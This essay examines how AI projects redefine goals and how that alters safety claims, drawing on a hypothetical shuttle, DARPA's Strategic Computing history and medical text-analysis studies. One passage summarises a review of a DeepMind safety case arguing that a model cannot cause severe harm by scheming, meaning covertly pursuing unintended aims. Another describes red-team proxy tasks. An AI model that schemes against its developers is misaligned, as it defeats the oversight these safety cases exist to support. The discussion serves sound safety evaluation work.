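# How AI projects redefine their goals when systems fall short, and which safety claims still hold

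## What an AI project promises and what a safety claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) projects usually start with a public goal, such as a car that drives itself, a hospital alarm that spots an infection before doctors do, or a model that can do a programmer's job. Many fall short, and their developers then often switch to a smaller or different goal and report success on that. Automated driving is the best-known example. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

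A change of goal matters for safety because developers make safety promises about the system they set out to build. A promise that a driverless car will crash less often than a human driver applies to a particular machine doing a particular job. If the job changes, the promise may no longer be true, and nobody may have checked whether it is.

Suppose a university announces a driverless shuttle. It says the shuttle will take passengers anywhere they ask, at any hour and in any weather, with no staff on board, and will be at least as safe as a bus with a human driver. Three years later, the shuttle runs a loop of six campus stops, only in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 25 miles an hour, with an attendant on board who can press a button to stop it. The university still advertises it as driverless and as safe as a human driver.

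### Goals, measures and settings

A goal is the outcome a project aims for, and it normally comes from a problem. For example, if students who finish late have no way home, their university might aim to provide transport at every hour. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025), a study of machine-learning tools for hospitals, also describes a problem leading to a goal, which then determines what the tool must be able to do.

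A success criterion is the stated test of whether a project has met its goal. For the shuttle, it might be a full year of service to every address in town, day and night, with nobody from the university on board. Kernahan and colleagues want developers to set such criteria before design begins, along with the conditions under which they would abandon the project. Without these, a project can continue indefinitely, with each redesign serving a lesser goal while the main one becomes less attainable.

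A criterion also needs a measurement, and the measurement can be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people use it to track. Kernahan and colleagues describe an American tool for finding patients with high care needs. Its target variable, the quantity that developers train a model to predict, came from historical insurance claims for treatment. Those claims were a poor record of need, so the tool did not pick out the patients who needed the most care. A measure of the shuttle's driving could have a similar problem. If the university uses the share of trips on which the attendant never touched the button, the score will rise when the shuttle drives better, but also when the attendant stops paying attention.

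Intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which a company sells a product or a regulator approves it. The shuttle is for carrying passengers round a campus, so using it to move hospital patients on stretchers would be outside its intended use. The operational design domain is a more technical term that comes from driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS means automated driving system. The vehicle must recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, road markings, type of road and geographical area.

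Standardland's *ODD*, which gives the standard definition of an operational design domain, includes an example very close to the shuttle as it now runs. The vehicle in the example operates only in a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. The original promise was for level 5, the top of the car industry's scale of automation, where the domain is unlimited. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the international standard, describes this as "operation is possible everywhere".

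### Safety, reliability and inability

A safety claim is a statement that a given system causes no more than a specified amount of harm when it does a specified task under specified conditions, for example that a shuttle injures at most one person per million trips on the campus loop in daylight. A reliability claim is a statement that a system performs its task correctly at a specified rate under specified conditions, for example that the shuttle completes 99 percent of its loops without help.

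Reliability and safety are different, though easily confused. A shuttle that halts for every blowing leaf is unreliable but may never hurt anyone. A 99 percent completion rate is the same whether the remaining loops ended with a flat battery or an injured cyclist. The European Commission draws a related distinction between functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions, and operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as sensors missing a pedestrian in fog or a passenger making a foreseeable mistake. A record of few breakdowns is therefore no evidence of operational safety.

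An inability claim is a statement that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. For example, a developer might argue that a chatbot cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it fails every test of the skills involved. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to support such a claim. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, works out how users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the real attack. The claim is supported if the system fails these tasks even after its developers have trained it specifically to pass them.

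The conclusion still assumes that the extra training was good enough to bring out any hidden ability, that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and that the system stays incapable while it learns or while people modify it in use. The last assumption is a strong one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it with training that makes the system refuse forbidden requests in tested scenarios. Refusing in tests is much weaker than being unable to comply after any modification.

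### The parts of a full safety claim

Engineers in older industries set out such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which gives the usual definition that the argument must show a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For the shuttle, a safety case would combine the injury figures, the test results and the attendant's duties into one argument about the loop. The format has now reached driverless vehicles worldwide. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, records that the draft UN rules required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts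 first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the adopted version as built around that approach.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics accuse them of giving false assurance, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Whether or not safety cases reduce accidents, they require a developer to write down what the claim is about, which readers need to know when the project's goal has changed.

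A complete safety claim has eight parts: the system version, the task, the conditions, the role of any human, the harm measured, the threshold, the evidence and the period of validity. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a claim in which some of these were missing or unclear. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the system was the language model alone or also included the tools, memory and software around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or use by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of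 around a billion dollars of losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also found that the headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than the argument for it, which dealt only with scheming. They listed this as a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a step in a safety case and must be answered before the conclusion holds. However, they judged DeepMind's argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing AI models, and they were unsure whether the company had ever used it to decide on a release.

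Driving regulation defines some of the parts more exactly. The European rules give approved software an identification number and require the vehicle's records to show which software was present at each logged event. They allow an on-board operator to switch the system off or ask it to stop, but not to drive. The shuttle's attendant would fit that description. The same regulation uses "fully automated" for vehicles confined to a predefined area or route, so the university could keep that label for a service far smaller than the one it promised.

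A threshold can be an absolute number or a comparison. For a general-purpose AI model, Buhl and colleagues give the example of treating the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or more. The UN rules instead require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a case might remain valid for two years, or until the model improves beyond what its developer allowed for. DeepMind's argument covered the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues thought this boundary too informal and would tie expiry to measurable triggers such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment.

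Here is the shuttle's safety claim, before and after.

| Part of the claim | As promised | As run |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The software planned for launch | The current release, set up for one loop |
| Task | Carry passengers between any two addresses | Carry passengers between six stops |
| Conditions | Every road, hour and weather | Campus loop, daylight, dry weather, up to 25 mph |
| Role of the human | None | An attendant can stop the shuttle |
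| Harm measured | Injuries to anyone, on board or outside | The same |
| Threshold | No more injuries per trip than human-driven buses | The same words, but the fair comparison is now with buses on that loop in daylight |
| Evidence | Simulations and track tests in all conditions | A year of trips on the loop with an attendant aboard |
| Period of validity | The life of the vehicle | Until the next change of software or route |

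Six parts of the claim have changed outright. The threshold has the same wording but a different meaning, and only the harm is unchanged. A change to a project's goal usually alters at least one part of its safety claim, because the success criterion and the claim both concern a system doing a task under some conditions. But if the university had only halved its target for passenger numbers, every row of the table could have stayed the same.

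Developers change goals in a handful of main ways:

- They narrow the places, hours, weather or users that the system has to handle.
- They bring back a human supervisor, or turn a system that acts into one that advises.
- They measure something easier to obtain than the thing that mattered.
- They change which cases count towards the result.
- They lower the threshold, or choose an easier comparison.
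- They offer a demonstration or a research finding in place of a working service.
- They make a firm commitment conditional.

### Sound revision and quiet redefinition

None of these moves is wrong in itself. Kernahan and colleagues point out that designers routinely adjust their goals as they learn more, and sometimes learn that they had misunderstood the problem. The university might survey its students and find that hardly anyone wants a ride across town at three in the morning, while hundreds want a dependable link between the library and the station. The loop would then be a better goal than the original one. But if students are still stranded at night and the goal changed only because the shuttle cannot see in the dark, the original need can be forgotten. Kernahan and colleagues fear this could happen with some clinical problems.

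Narrowing a project's goal may still be the right decision for safety. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright, low sun. He advises that if engineers cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough within its stated conditions, they may need to restrict those conditions further.

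Some invented numbers show how much this can achieve. Suppose the shuttle would injure 1 person per million trips by day and 9 by night, that human-driven buses injure 1.5 by day and 4 by night, and that 30 percent of trips are at night. Round the clock, the shuttle's rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 injuries per million trips, against 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.25 for the buses, so it fails its own threshold. By day alone it passes, with 1 against 1.5, although the shuttle itself is unchanged. But the university must then use the buses' daytime rate too. Comparing the shuttle's daytime rate of 1 with the buses' round-the-clock rate of 2.25 would make it look more than twice as safe, when it actually causes a third fewer injuries. The European Commission's definition of unreasonable risk includes this precaution by comparing a driverless vehicle with a manually driven one in comparable services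 and situations inside the same operational design domain.

Restricting a vehicle to certain conditions also creates work for its makers. Hawkins notes that they must show that the vehicle detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, by stopping or by handing control to a human driver. Unlike a shuttle designed for all weather, one restricted to dry daylight needs a plan for a sudden storm.

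Quiet redefinition is a change of success criterion after which the developer stops reporting results on the old criterion, or nobody re-examines the claims that depended on it. Whether the developer announced the change also helps distinguish quiet redefinition from sound revision.

An announcement gives outsiders a date and sometimes a reason, but it is not enough alone. The university would also keep reporting on the old criterion by publishing the number of night trips its shuttle has run across town with no attendant, even while that number is zero. This takes almost no effort and would let everyone see if the shuttle ever did what its makers first promised. Re-examining the claims takes more effort, because someone has to go through the eight parts and restate or withdraw whatever no longer fits.

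Organisations often drop targets and cannot report on every one indefinitely, so the questions matter most for criteria that somebody outside the project relied on, such as a regulator, a hospital or a passenger deciding whether to get in. An internal target that was never published does not need such a record. A project can also redefine its goal quietly without intending to mislead anyone, simply because nobody remembered to update a brochure. The university could hold a press conference about the loop, the daylight hours and the attendant, and publish its figure of zero every month, but it would still fail the third question if the advertisements still promised a shuttle as safe as a human driver and nobody had checked what that now means.

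## How budgets and demonstrations change a programme's goal

The shuttle is invented, but the goal of a real US military programme changed in a similar way. From 1983 to 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing. DARPA set out to build intelligent machines, but by the end the programme's main product was fast computers.

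Roland and Shiman give the fullest account in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew funding before they had finished, and never gave them full access to its records. They relied instead on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept in attics and garages.

### What DARPA promised in 1983

*Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan DARPA used to seek money from Congress, gives the overall goal as a broad base of "machine intelligence technology". DARPA planned to demonstrate this technology on three military problems. A land vehicle would scout enemy territory without a driver, a "pilot's associate" would take over routine work in the cockpit and advise on tactics, and a battle management system would help naval commanders predict what an enemy might do and choose a response. DARPA expected the first five years to cost about $600 million.

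The land vehicle was to travel up to 50 km across country at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would plan its own route from a digital map, avoid unmapped obstacles, recognise landmarks, identify targets when it arrived and report back. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need to process at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could then manage. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet.

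Some of the success criteria were clear. DARPA would judge the pilot's associate by comparing how well pilots fought with and without it, on flight ranges fitted with measuring equipment. The agency also warned that it might change the demonstrations, for example by replacing the land vehicle with an underwater one.

These promises came out of an argument inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software and then see what they made possible. He compared research to Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, since the explorers could not have said in advance what they would find. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to persuade Congress, and he wanted specific military uses with dates.

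Kahn's draft of May 1983 gave military applications only $130.5 million of the $689 million budget. Cooper thought Congress would not accept this. When Kahn went into hospital that September, Cooper had another manager, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around the three applications. Kahn then collected forecasts from outside experts for the timelines, but insisted that the document carry neither his name nor Conway's.

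Kahn and Cooper never settled their disagreement. The finished plan contained both a pyramid, which showed the applications resting on layers of research, and a set of timelines, which showed all the work leading to results by set dates. Roland and Shiman argue that the two were incompatible. They add that, in practice, engineers had to start designing the applications before anyone had done the research the designs depended on.

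### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and, as he later recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers protested, and Kelly settled for a schedule that he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a contract worth $10.6 million over 42 months to build the vehicle. The first demonstration was due in November 1985, but late in 1984 DARPA added one for May. Roland and Shiman suggest it may have been timed to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. By May, some of the research groups that should have been supplying vision software still had no contracts.

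Martin Marietta therefore bought most of the parts off the shelf. The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box 14 feet long with a video camera on top. Its software found the edges of the road in each picture, calculated the centre line and steered along it. If the pictures were no use, the vehicle could drive without them for a while, estimating its position from its compass and the distance it had covered.

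| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of mostly straight paved road, driving blind no more than 25 percent of the time | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, with 870 metres under visual control |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn round and return, with no blind driving | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
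| June 1986 | A further demonstration, after an overhaul of the vision software | Went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press a few weeks later |
| Summer 1987 | A cross-country test by a team from Hughes, another contractor | The first time an autonomous vehicle had crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered round plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h |

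This was real progress in two and a half years, but it was still far from the 1983 goal. The vehicle's top speed in November 1987 was a third of what DARPA had promised, and it reached that speed on a road. The Hughes test came closest to the original task, but it was not one of the formal demonstrations.

The passes were also weak evidence of how the vehicle would perform elsewhere. Its vision system gave different results from month to month and from one test to the next. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road interfered with it, and in autumn so did low sunlight glinting off pebbles in the surface. A successful run supported a reliability claim about one test site near Denver in suitable light, but it could not show how often the vehicle would stay on an unfamiliar road in November.

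Preparing for the demonstrations took up most of the team's time. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests, including 60 over the whole track. DARPA had also intended university researchers to try out new software on the vehicle, but there was little time for experiments that might fail and would not help with the next demonstration.

The deadlines also affected the choice of software. One early method of finding the road assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. It ran quickly but was inaccurate and failed on slopes. An observer from a support contractor worried that the schedule was encouraging Martin Marietta to cut corners like this. Another company's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its engineers could not test it in a car park. Because the milestones required speed, the company neglected questions that researchers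 could study better at low speeds, such as how to divide a picture into its parts.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University grew frustrated and asked for money to build a vehicle of their own. Navlab, a converted van, moved at 10 centimetres a second in its early tests. The researchers had no public schedule to meet, so they could use it to try ideas that might not work.

On 6 November 1987, the day after the land vehicle's best demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers came to Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the work "too much demo-driven". He said Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to put together for the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers wanted to use. It cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending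 more than $13 million on the first phase. The army, the intended customer, had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was so huge, slow and white that it would be an easy target.

### From machine intelligence to fast computers

Meanwhile, the aim of the whole programme was changing without any one person deciding it. Several DARPA managers moved money and attention over about four years, and a larger government programme then took over the part that was doing best.

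The change began with a shortage of money. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law that forced automatic cuts in federal spending. Between January and July 1986 DARPA's computing work lost 31 percent of its budget for the year, and managers had to choose what to protect.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in late 1987, cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He believed AI was possible in principle but that researchers lacked the ideas to make it work, and he compared their efforts to rowing to the moon. He put what money he could into parallel computers, which split a job among many processors and were improving quickly. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, supported the cuts and pressed for more.

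Stephen Squires ran the work on parallel computers. In the 1983 plan, these machines were a means of running intelligent software. By 1987 Squires was aiming for a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second, mainly for scientific and engineering calculations such as aircraft design. Roland and Shiman conclude that he had come to treat speed as an end in itself.

Fields became director of DARPA in 1989 and put Squires in charge of Strategic Computing. Squires drafted a plan for a second phase, which listed machine intelligence under software instead of giving it its own level in the pyramid. DARPA never released the plan. The agency had published its last annual report on the programme in 1988, and Fields did not mention Strategic Computing by name when he testified on the budget in March 1990.

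By then DARPA was treating high-performance computing as a separate programme. The White House science office had published a plan for a national effort in September 1989, and in 1991 Congress passed a law to support one. Squires's work became a central part of that effort. Some AI research continued, and Schwartz's successor, Barry Boehm, restored much of its funding. But nobody went back to the goals of 1983, and Strategic Computing ended almost unnoticed on 30 June 1993.

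Schwartz may well have been right to change priorities. Parallel computers were producing results, while the vision and expert systems that the land vehicle needed were not ready. (An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists.) But DARPA gave Congress no formal account of which promises it had kept, which it had dropped and why, so this was a quiet redefinition even if the new goal was better.

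### Three explanations

Researchers who study organisations have several explanations for changes like this. Goal displacement, in which people begin to treat a means as the end, describes the land vehicle project very well. DARPA introduced demonstrations to measure progress and push researchers towards useful work, but the engineers then had to put passing the next demonstration ahead of that work.

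It also fits Squires's pursuit of speed. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for concentrating on hardware when the software was still too primitive to make the new machines useful. It does not fit Schwartz, who had considered machine intelligence and decided it was a poor investment at the time, rather than losing sight of it.

Escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep spending on a failing project because of the money and reputation already invested in it, poorly explains these cases. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle less than four years after signing the contract and only months after the vehicle's most impressive performance. Schwartz readily cut expert systems, which had been central to the original plan.

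Strategic Computing received its largest annual budget, $132 million, in 1988, the same year that DARPA cancelled the vehicle. Changing the programme's goal allowed the agency to end projects that were failing without giving up the money.

A simpler explanation is that funders want promises with deadlines. Cooper said openly that he needed such promises to sell the programme, and that need explains the three applications, the timelines and the pressure for public demonstrations. Kahn's alternative might have avoided these problems, but Congress might have refused to fund it.

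Pressure for results also affected the pilot's associate, although sources differ on who applied it. An essay by the Good Science Project, a group that writes about how governments fund research, describes a simulated flight in March 1988. The software did its job well but took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flying. Its developers were not worried, because they expected faster computers within a few years. According to the essay, the air force was so pleased that it decided to prepare the system for real aircraft. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA ordered the change because of political pressure for usable products, that the order shocked people on the project, and that the engineers then chose more conservative technology. Officials declared the final demonstration in 1992 an unqualified success, but no air force pilot was using such a system by the end of the decade.

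The battle management work had the same funders and did much better, so promises with deadlines cannot fully explain the other projects' results. DARPA installed one of its systems near the operations room of the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and fed it the same data the staff used. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 a program that tracked the readiness of ships could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours.

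The fleet's officers needed the software to work every day, so its developers gained little by preparing for a single good demonstration. The land vehicle had no such users. Demonstrations were the main evidence people outside the project saw, so passing them mattered much more.

### Benefits that nobody promised

The programme's defenders can point to several successes, some of which it had promised. The navy got useful planning software, and Roland and Shiman judge that the work on speech recognition and on understanding written language met or exceeded its 1983 targets.

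Other benefits were not in the plan. The best known is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which Boehm added around 1990. Military planners used to spend days or weeks working out by hand which ships and aircraft should carry which troops and equipment, and DART cut this to hours. The military used it in 1990 to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. They do not say who made this estimate or how. Checking it would mean comparing the cost of the move with what it would have cost using the old methods, and the saving with the AI budget. DART was clearly useful, but that does not establish that it paid for the rest of the AI spending.

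Research on vehicles outlasted the land vehicle itself. Carnegie Mellon had five Navlabs by 1995. A later DARPA programme paid for the second, which reached 62 miles an hour (about 100 km/h) on the highway. That is faster than the 60 km/h promised in 1983, though on a much easier surface. Navlab II also used neural networks, a technique Strategic Computing had largely dismissed. When Roland and Shiman published their history, no Navlab could do everything DARPA had promised of the original vehicle, but all of them were far more capable than anything that existed when Strategic Computing began.

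Kahn would not have found this odd, since unexpected benefits are a normal result of research if researchers cannot know in advance what they will find. Failures are normal too, and by some estimates as many as 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail. Anyone judging whether the billion dollars was well spent should therefore count DART and Navlab, but should also count the failures and ask what else the money could have bought. Strategic Computing had 153 projects under way by late 1987, and a programme of that size will almost always produce a few successes.

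Unexpected benefits are much less useful for judging whether DARPA did what it said it would do. DART does not make the 1983 forecasts any more accurate, and it doesn't show an army that wants a driverless scout vehicle whether the vehicle will detect a ditch. This is easy to forget because almost any useful program could count towards DARPA's broadest goal, a base of machine intelligence technology. But DARPA could fail to keep its narrower promises, such as a vehicle that would drive itself 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. Congress never asked DARPA to account for those promises, and Roland and Shiman argue that it should require such an account whenever it pays for research on this scale.

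## Medical tools built for a goal the data cannot support

DARPA's managers changed their goals because of money and public demonstrations, but developers of medical AI often change theirs because of limits in the available records. For example, a hospital may want to know which of its patients are depressed, while its records show only which ones a doctor has diagnosed with depression.

Kernahan and colleagues looked for this problem in published research. In August 2024 they searched two databases for papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 on tools that help clinicians make decisions by analysing free text in patient records, such as referral letters and doctors' notes. The search returned 72 records, or 54 without duplicates. Screening reduced these to 17 and then to 10 papers that described how researchers had developed a model of this kind.

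For each of the ten papers, Kernahan and colleagues worked out what the model would have to predict to serve the clinical goal in the introduction, and where the correct answers would have to come from. They then compared this ideal target variable with the one the developers had used. The two clearly differed in three papers. The other seven may also be flawed, because Kernahan and colleagues had no access to the full datasets and could find only the problems visible in the papers.

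### Sorting referral letters in Queensland

Public hospitals in Queensland, Australia, sort referrals to specialists into three categories. Patients in category 1 should get an appointment within a month, category 2 within three months and category 3 within a year. Clinicians sort the referral letters by hand and do not always follow the state's published guidelines. In *Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria*, Abdel-Hafez, Jones and colleagues (2023) set out to sort letters to ear, nose and throat clinics more quickly. They also wanted the categories to match the guidelines, so that patients would have fairer access to specialists.

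To test such a tool properly, the team needed letters labelled with the category that the guidelines required. Its 17,378 letters were instead labelled with the category that clinicians had chosen. Relabelling them would have cost too much, so the team measured how often the tool agreed with the clinicians' choices.

Kernahan and colleagues describe the model as trained on those past decisions, but that does not quite fit the best version, which compared the medical terms in each letter with keywords that clinicians had drawn from the guidelines. It looked for the closest match by counting how many characters would have to change to turn one text into the other. The team tried more than 150 combinations of methods and recommended this one because it agreed most often with the old categories. The mismatch therefore remained, since a version that followed the guidelines more closely could have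 scored lower.

The best version matched the clinicians' decisions on 53.8 percent of letters. Abdel-Hafez and colleagues compare this with 33.3 percent for random guessing, but a program that put every letter in category 3 would have matched about 44 percent, because clinicians had put 7,568 of the letters there. The tool could therefore reproduce past decisions somewhat better than such a program, but the 53.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often it followed the guidelines.

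Some disagreements counted against the tool even though it had followed the guidelines. The guidelines put every adult with a lump in the head or neck in category 1, and the tool did this for all 101 such letters, but clinicians had put 24 of them in a lower category.

Abdel-Hafez and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool could make access fairer, which is a reasonable view for this one condition. But they also list reasons why clinicians depart from the guidelines, including a patient's other illnesses, so some of the departures may have been right for the patients. The tool also gave a lower category to about 38 percent of the letters that clinicians had marked as most urgent. Without correct labels, nobody can tell how many of those patients would have waited too long. The team left the analysis of clinical risks for later work, so the study supports no safety claim.

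### Depression during cancer treatment

Depression affects up to 20 percent of people with cancer, and doctors often miss it. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) wanted to identify patients at risk within the first month of chemotherapy or radiotherapy. They used the records of 16,159 patients in California and counted a patient as depressed only if a doctor had entered a diagnostic code for depression. In the first month, 437 patients, or 2.7 percent, received one.

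The gap between 20 percent and 2.7 percent does not measure how many cases doctors missed, because the team excluded anyone diagnosed in the previous year and the lower figure counts only one month of new diagnoses. But every undiagnosed patient is labeled healthy in the records. de Hond and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may never have mentioned their symptoms to a cancer doctor, and that some doctors may have ignored symptoms or failed to record them.

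Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed and doctors diagnose 30 of them. If models are scored against the doctors' diagnoses, one that copied the doctors would get a perfect score but miss the other 70 depressed patients. A model that found all 100 would appear to have raised 70 false alarms.

The best model in the study had an AUROC of 0.74. This means that if one patient who received a diagnosis and one who did not were chosen at random, the model would give the diagnosed patient the higher risk about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model can therefore partly predict whose depression a doctor will soon record, which might help a hospital plan how many psychologists to employ. The score is not evidence that the model can find patients whom doctors overlook, which is what it was built to do.

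The model used each patient's history of mental health care, and 43 percent of the diagnosed patients had taken antidepressants before, compared with 13 percent of the others. The model may therefore be best at finding people whose difficulties doctors already know about.

The model's false alarms are also hard to interpret, because some of the undiagnosed people it flagged may have been depressed too. At its most sensitive reported setting, it caught 140 of the 156 diagnosed patients in the test group, but it flagged 3,524 of the group's 5,387 people to do so. Only 4 percent of those it flagged received a diagnosis.

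The team tried other labels. Predicting antidepressant prescriptions gave a similar score of 0.75, and predicting referrals to a psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker gave 0.62. Neither label solves the problem, since doctors also prescribe antidepressants for anxiety and an overlooked patient may get no referral. Interviewing a sample of patients, whether or not they had a diagnosis, would be a much better test. A later review, *Risk prediction models for depression in cancer survivors*, found that studies in this field define and assess depression in different ways, and that all the studies it covered were retrospective.

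### Choosing a treatment for back pain

For *Natural Language Processing of Referral Letters for Machine Learning–Based Triaging of Patients* (2024), Fudickar, Bantel and colleagues worked with a spine centre in Groningen, the Netherlands. The clinical goal was to send each patient with low back pain to the treatment most likely to help: surgery, pain treatment by an anaesthesiologist, rehabilitation, or a minimal treatment based on information and advice.

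The model instead predicted where the centre's physician assistants had sent each patient before the first appointment. The data did not include what happened to patients afterwards, so the team could not tell whether a patient had got better or whether another treatment would have worked better.

The team tested whether adding information from referral letters improved predictions based on questionnaires alone. They used the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of patients predicted to go to a given treatment who went there) and recall (the share of patients who went there whom the model had identified). The best model's score rose from 0.355 to 0.535 when the team added the letters.

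The only useful details from the letters were whether the referring doctor had asked for anaesthesiology or rehabilitation. The model became better at predicting the assistants' decisions partly because its input now included these requests. Fudickar and colleagues note that the referring doctor influences the decision. If assistants tend to grant such requests, a model could predict their choices very well without improving anyone's treatment.

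The rise in the score shows that the letters contain information about these decisions that the questionnaires lack, whether or not the decisions were right. Kernahan and colleagues point out that the developers must also assume the gain would remain once someone had data on the best treatments. That seems doubtful, because a request for rehabilitation is much more direct evidence that a patient will be sent there than that rehabilitation will work.

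### Why development continued

All three teams knew about these problems and continued their projects. To find out why, Kernahan and colleagues went through each paper sentence by sentence and marked every goal, problem and benefit. They then checked which goals depended on having the right target variable. Each paper had at least one goal that did not depend on it and that the developers could still pursue with the data they had.

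One kind of substitute was part of the original clinical goal. The referral and depression teams had wanted to improve decisions and save clinicians time. The records could not support better decisions, so the teams concentrated on saving time. Neither discussed whether a tool could save much time without improving decisions. For instance, clinicians who cannot trust a suggested category still have to read the letter.

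Developers often defend such a tool as better than nothing. Kernahan and colleagues accept that it may meet a short-term need, but they worry that automating an old process will make its standards harder to change. The defence also needs its own evidence, because neither an agreement rate of 53.8 percent nor an AUROC of 0.74 measures how much time a clinician saves. The teams had moved to an easier goal but still had no measurement of whether they had met it.

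The back-pain team had a technical sub-goal of measuring how much an extra source of data improved predictions. For this comparison, the target variable had to be the same in both versions of the model, but it did not have to represent the best treatment.

Researchers also have goals of their own, such as publishing something new. The back-pain paper measured the value of a data source, the referral paper explored whether automation was feasible, and the depression paper applied prediction to a new group of patients. These aims are legitimate, but a study can achieve them without producing anything useful to a hospital. Kernahan and colleagues say that researchers should still report tools that fall short, so that others can work on the obstacles.

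None of the three teams doubted that its original problem was real, and all three problems remained. Patients in Queensland still waited different lengths of time for the same condition, cancer doctors still missed depression, and the Groningen centre still did not know which treatment would suit each patient best. Kernahan and colleagues call a problem "orphaned" when developers move on without solving it. They fear this will happen most to problems that need expensive new data, and they want clinical goals to determine what data researchers collect.

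Sometimes the records already contain a suitable target, such as a diagnosis. *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage* used family doctors' letters to predict which patients had rheumatoid arthritis, osteoarthritis or fibromyalgia before their first visit to a rheumatology clinic. The study could compare its predictions with diagnoses, and its models put high-risk patients nearer the front of the queue than the manual system had.

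### Accurate summaries that mislead

A change of goal does less damage if everyone who might use the tool knows about it. Kernahan and colleagues therefore compared each paper's short summary of its tool with the limitations described elsewhere in the text. They used the idea of misabstraction, which *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a representation that "omits critical contextual information" and causes problems when people use it in the real setting.

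de Troya and colleagues describe this as happening in two steps. Designers leave out details to make a problem manageable, and then they return the finished product to a place where those details matter. One of their examples is a Dutch employment agency's request for bids to build a job-matching system. The agency wrote that the quality of its matches would increase, but it set no measure of quality and no minimum standard. A supplier could have met every written requirement with a system that gave poor advice.

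A summary can be accurate and still be a misabstraction, if it omits a fact that the user needs.

| Paper | How its authors summarised the work | What a user would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Hafez and colleagues | A method to "automate the process of categorizing medical referrals based on clinical prioritization criteria" | The team judged the method by its agreement with past decisions that did not always follow those criteria |
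| de Hond and colleagues | A model to "identify patients with cancer at risk for depression" | Only patients with a recorded diagnosis counted as depressed |
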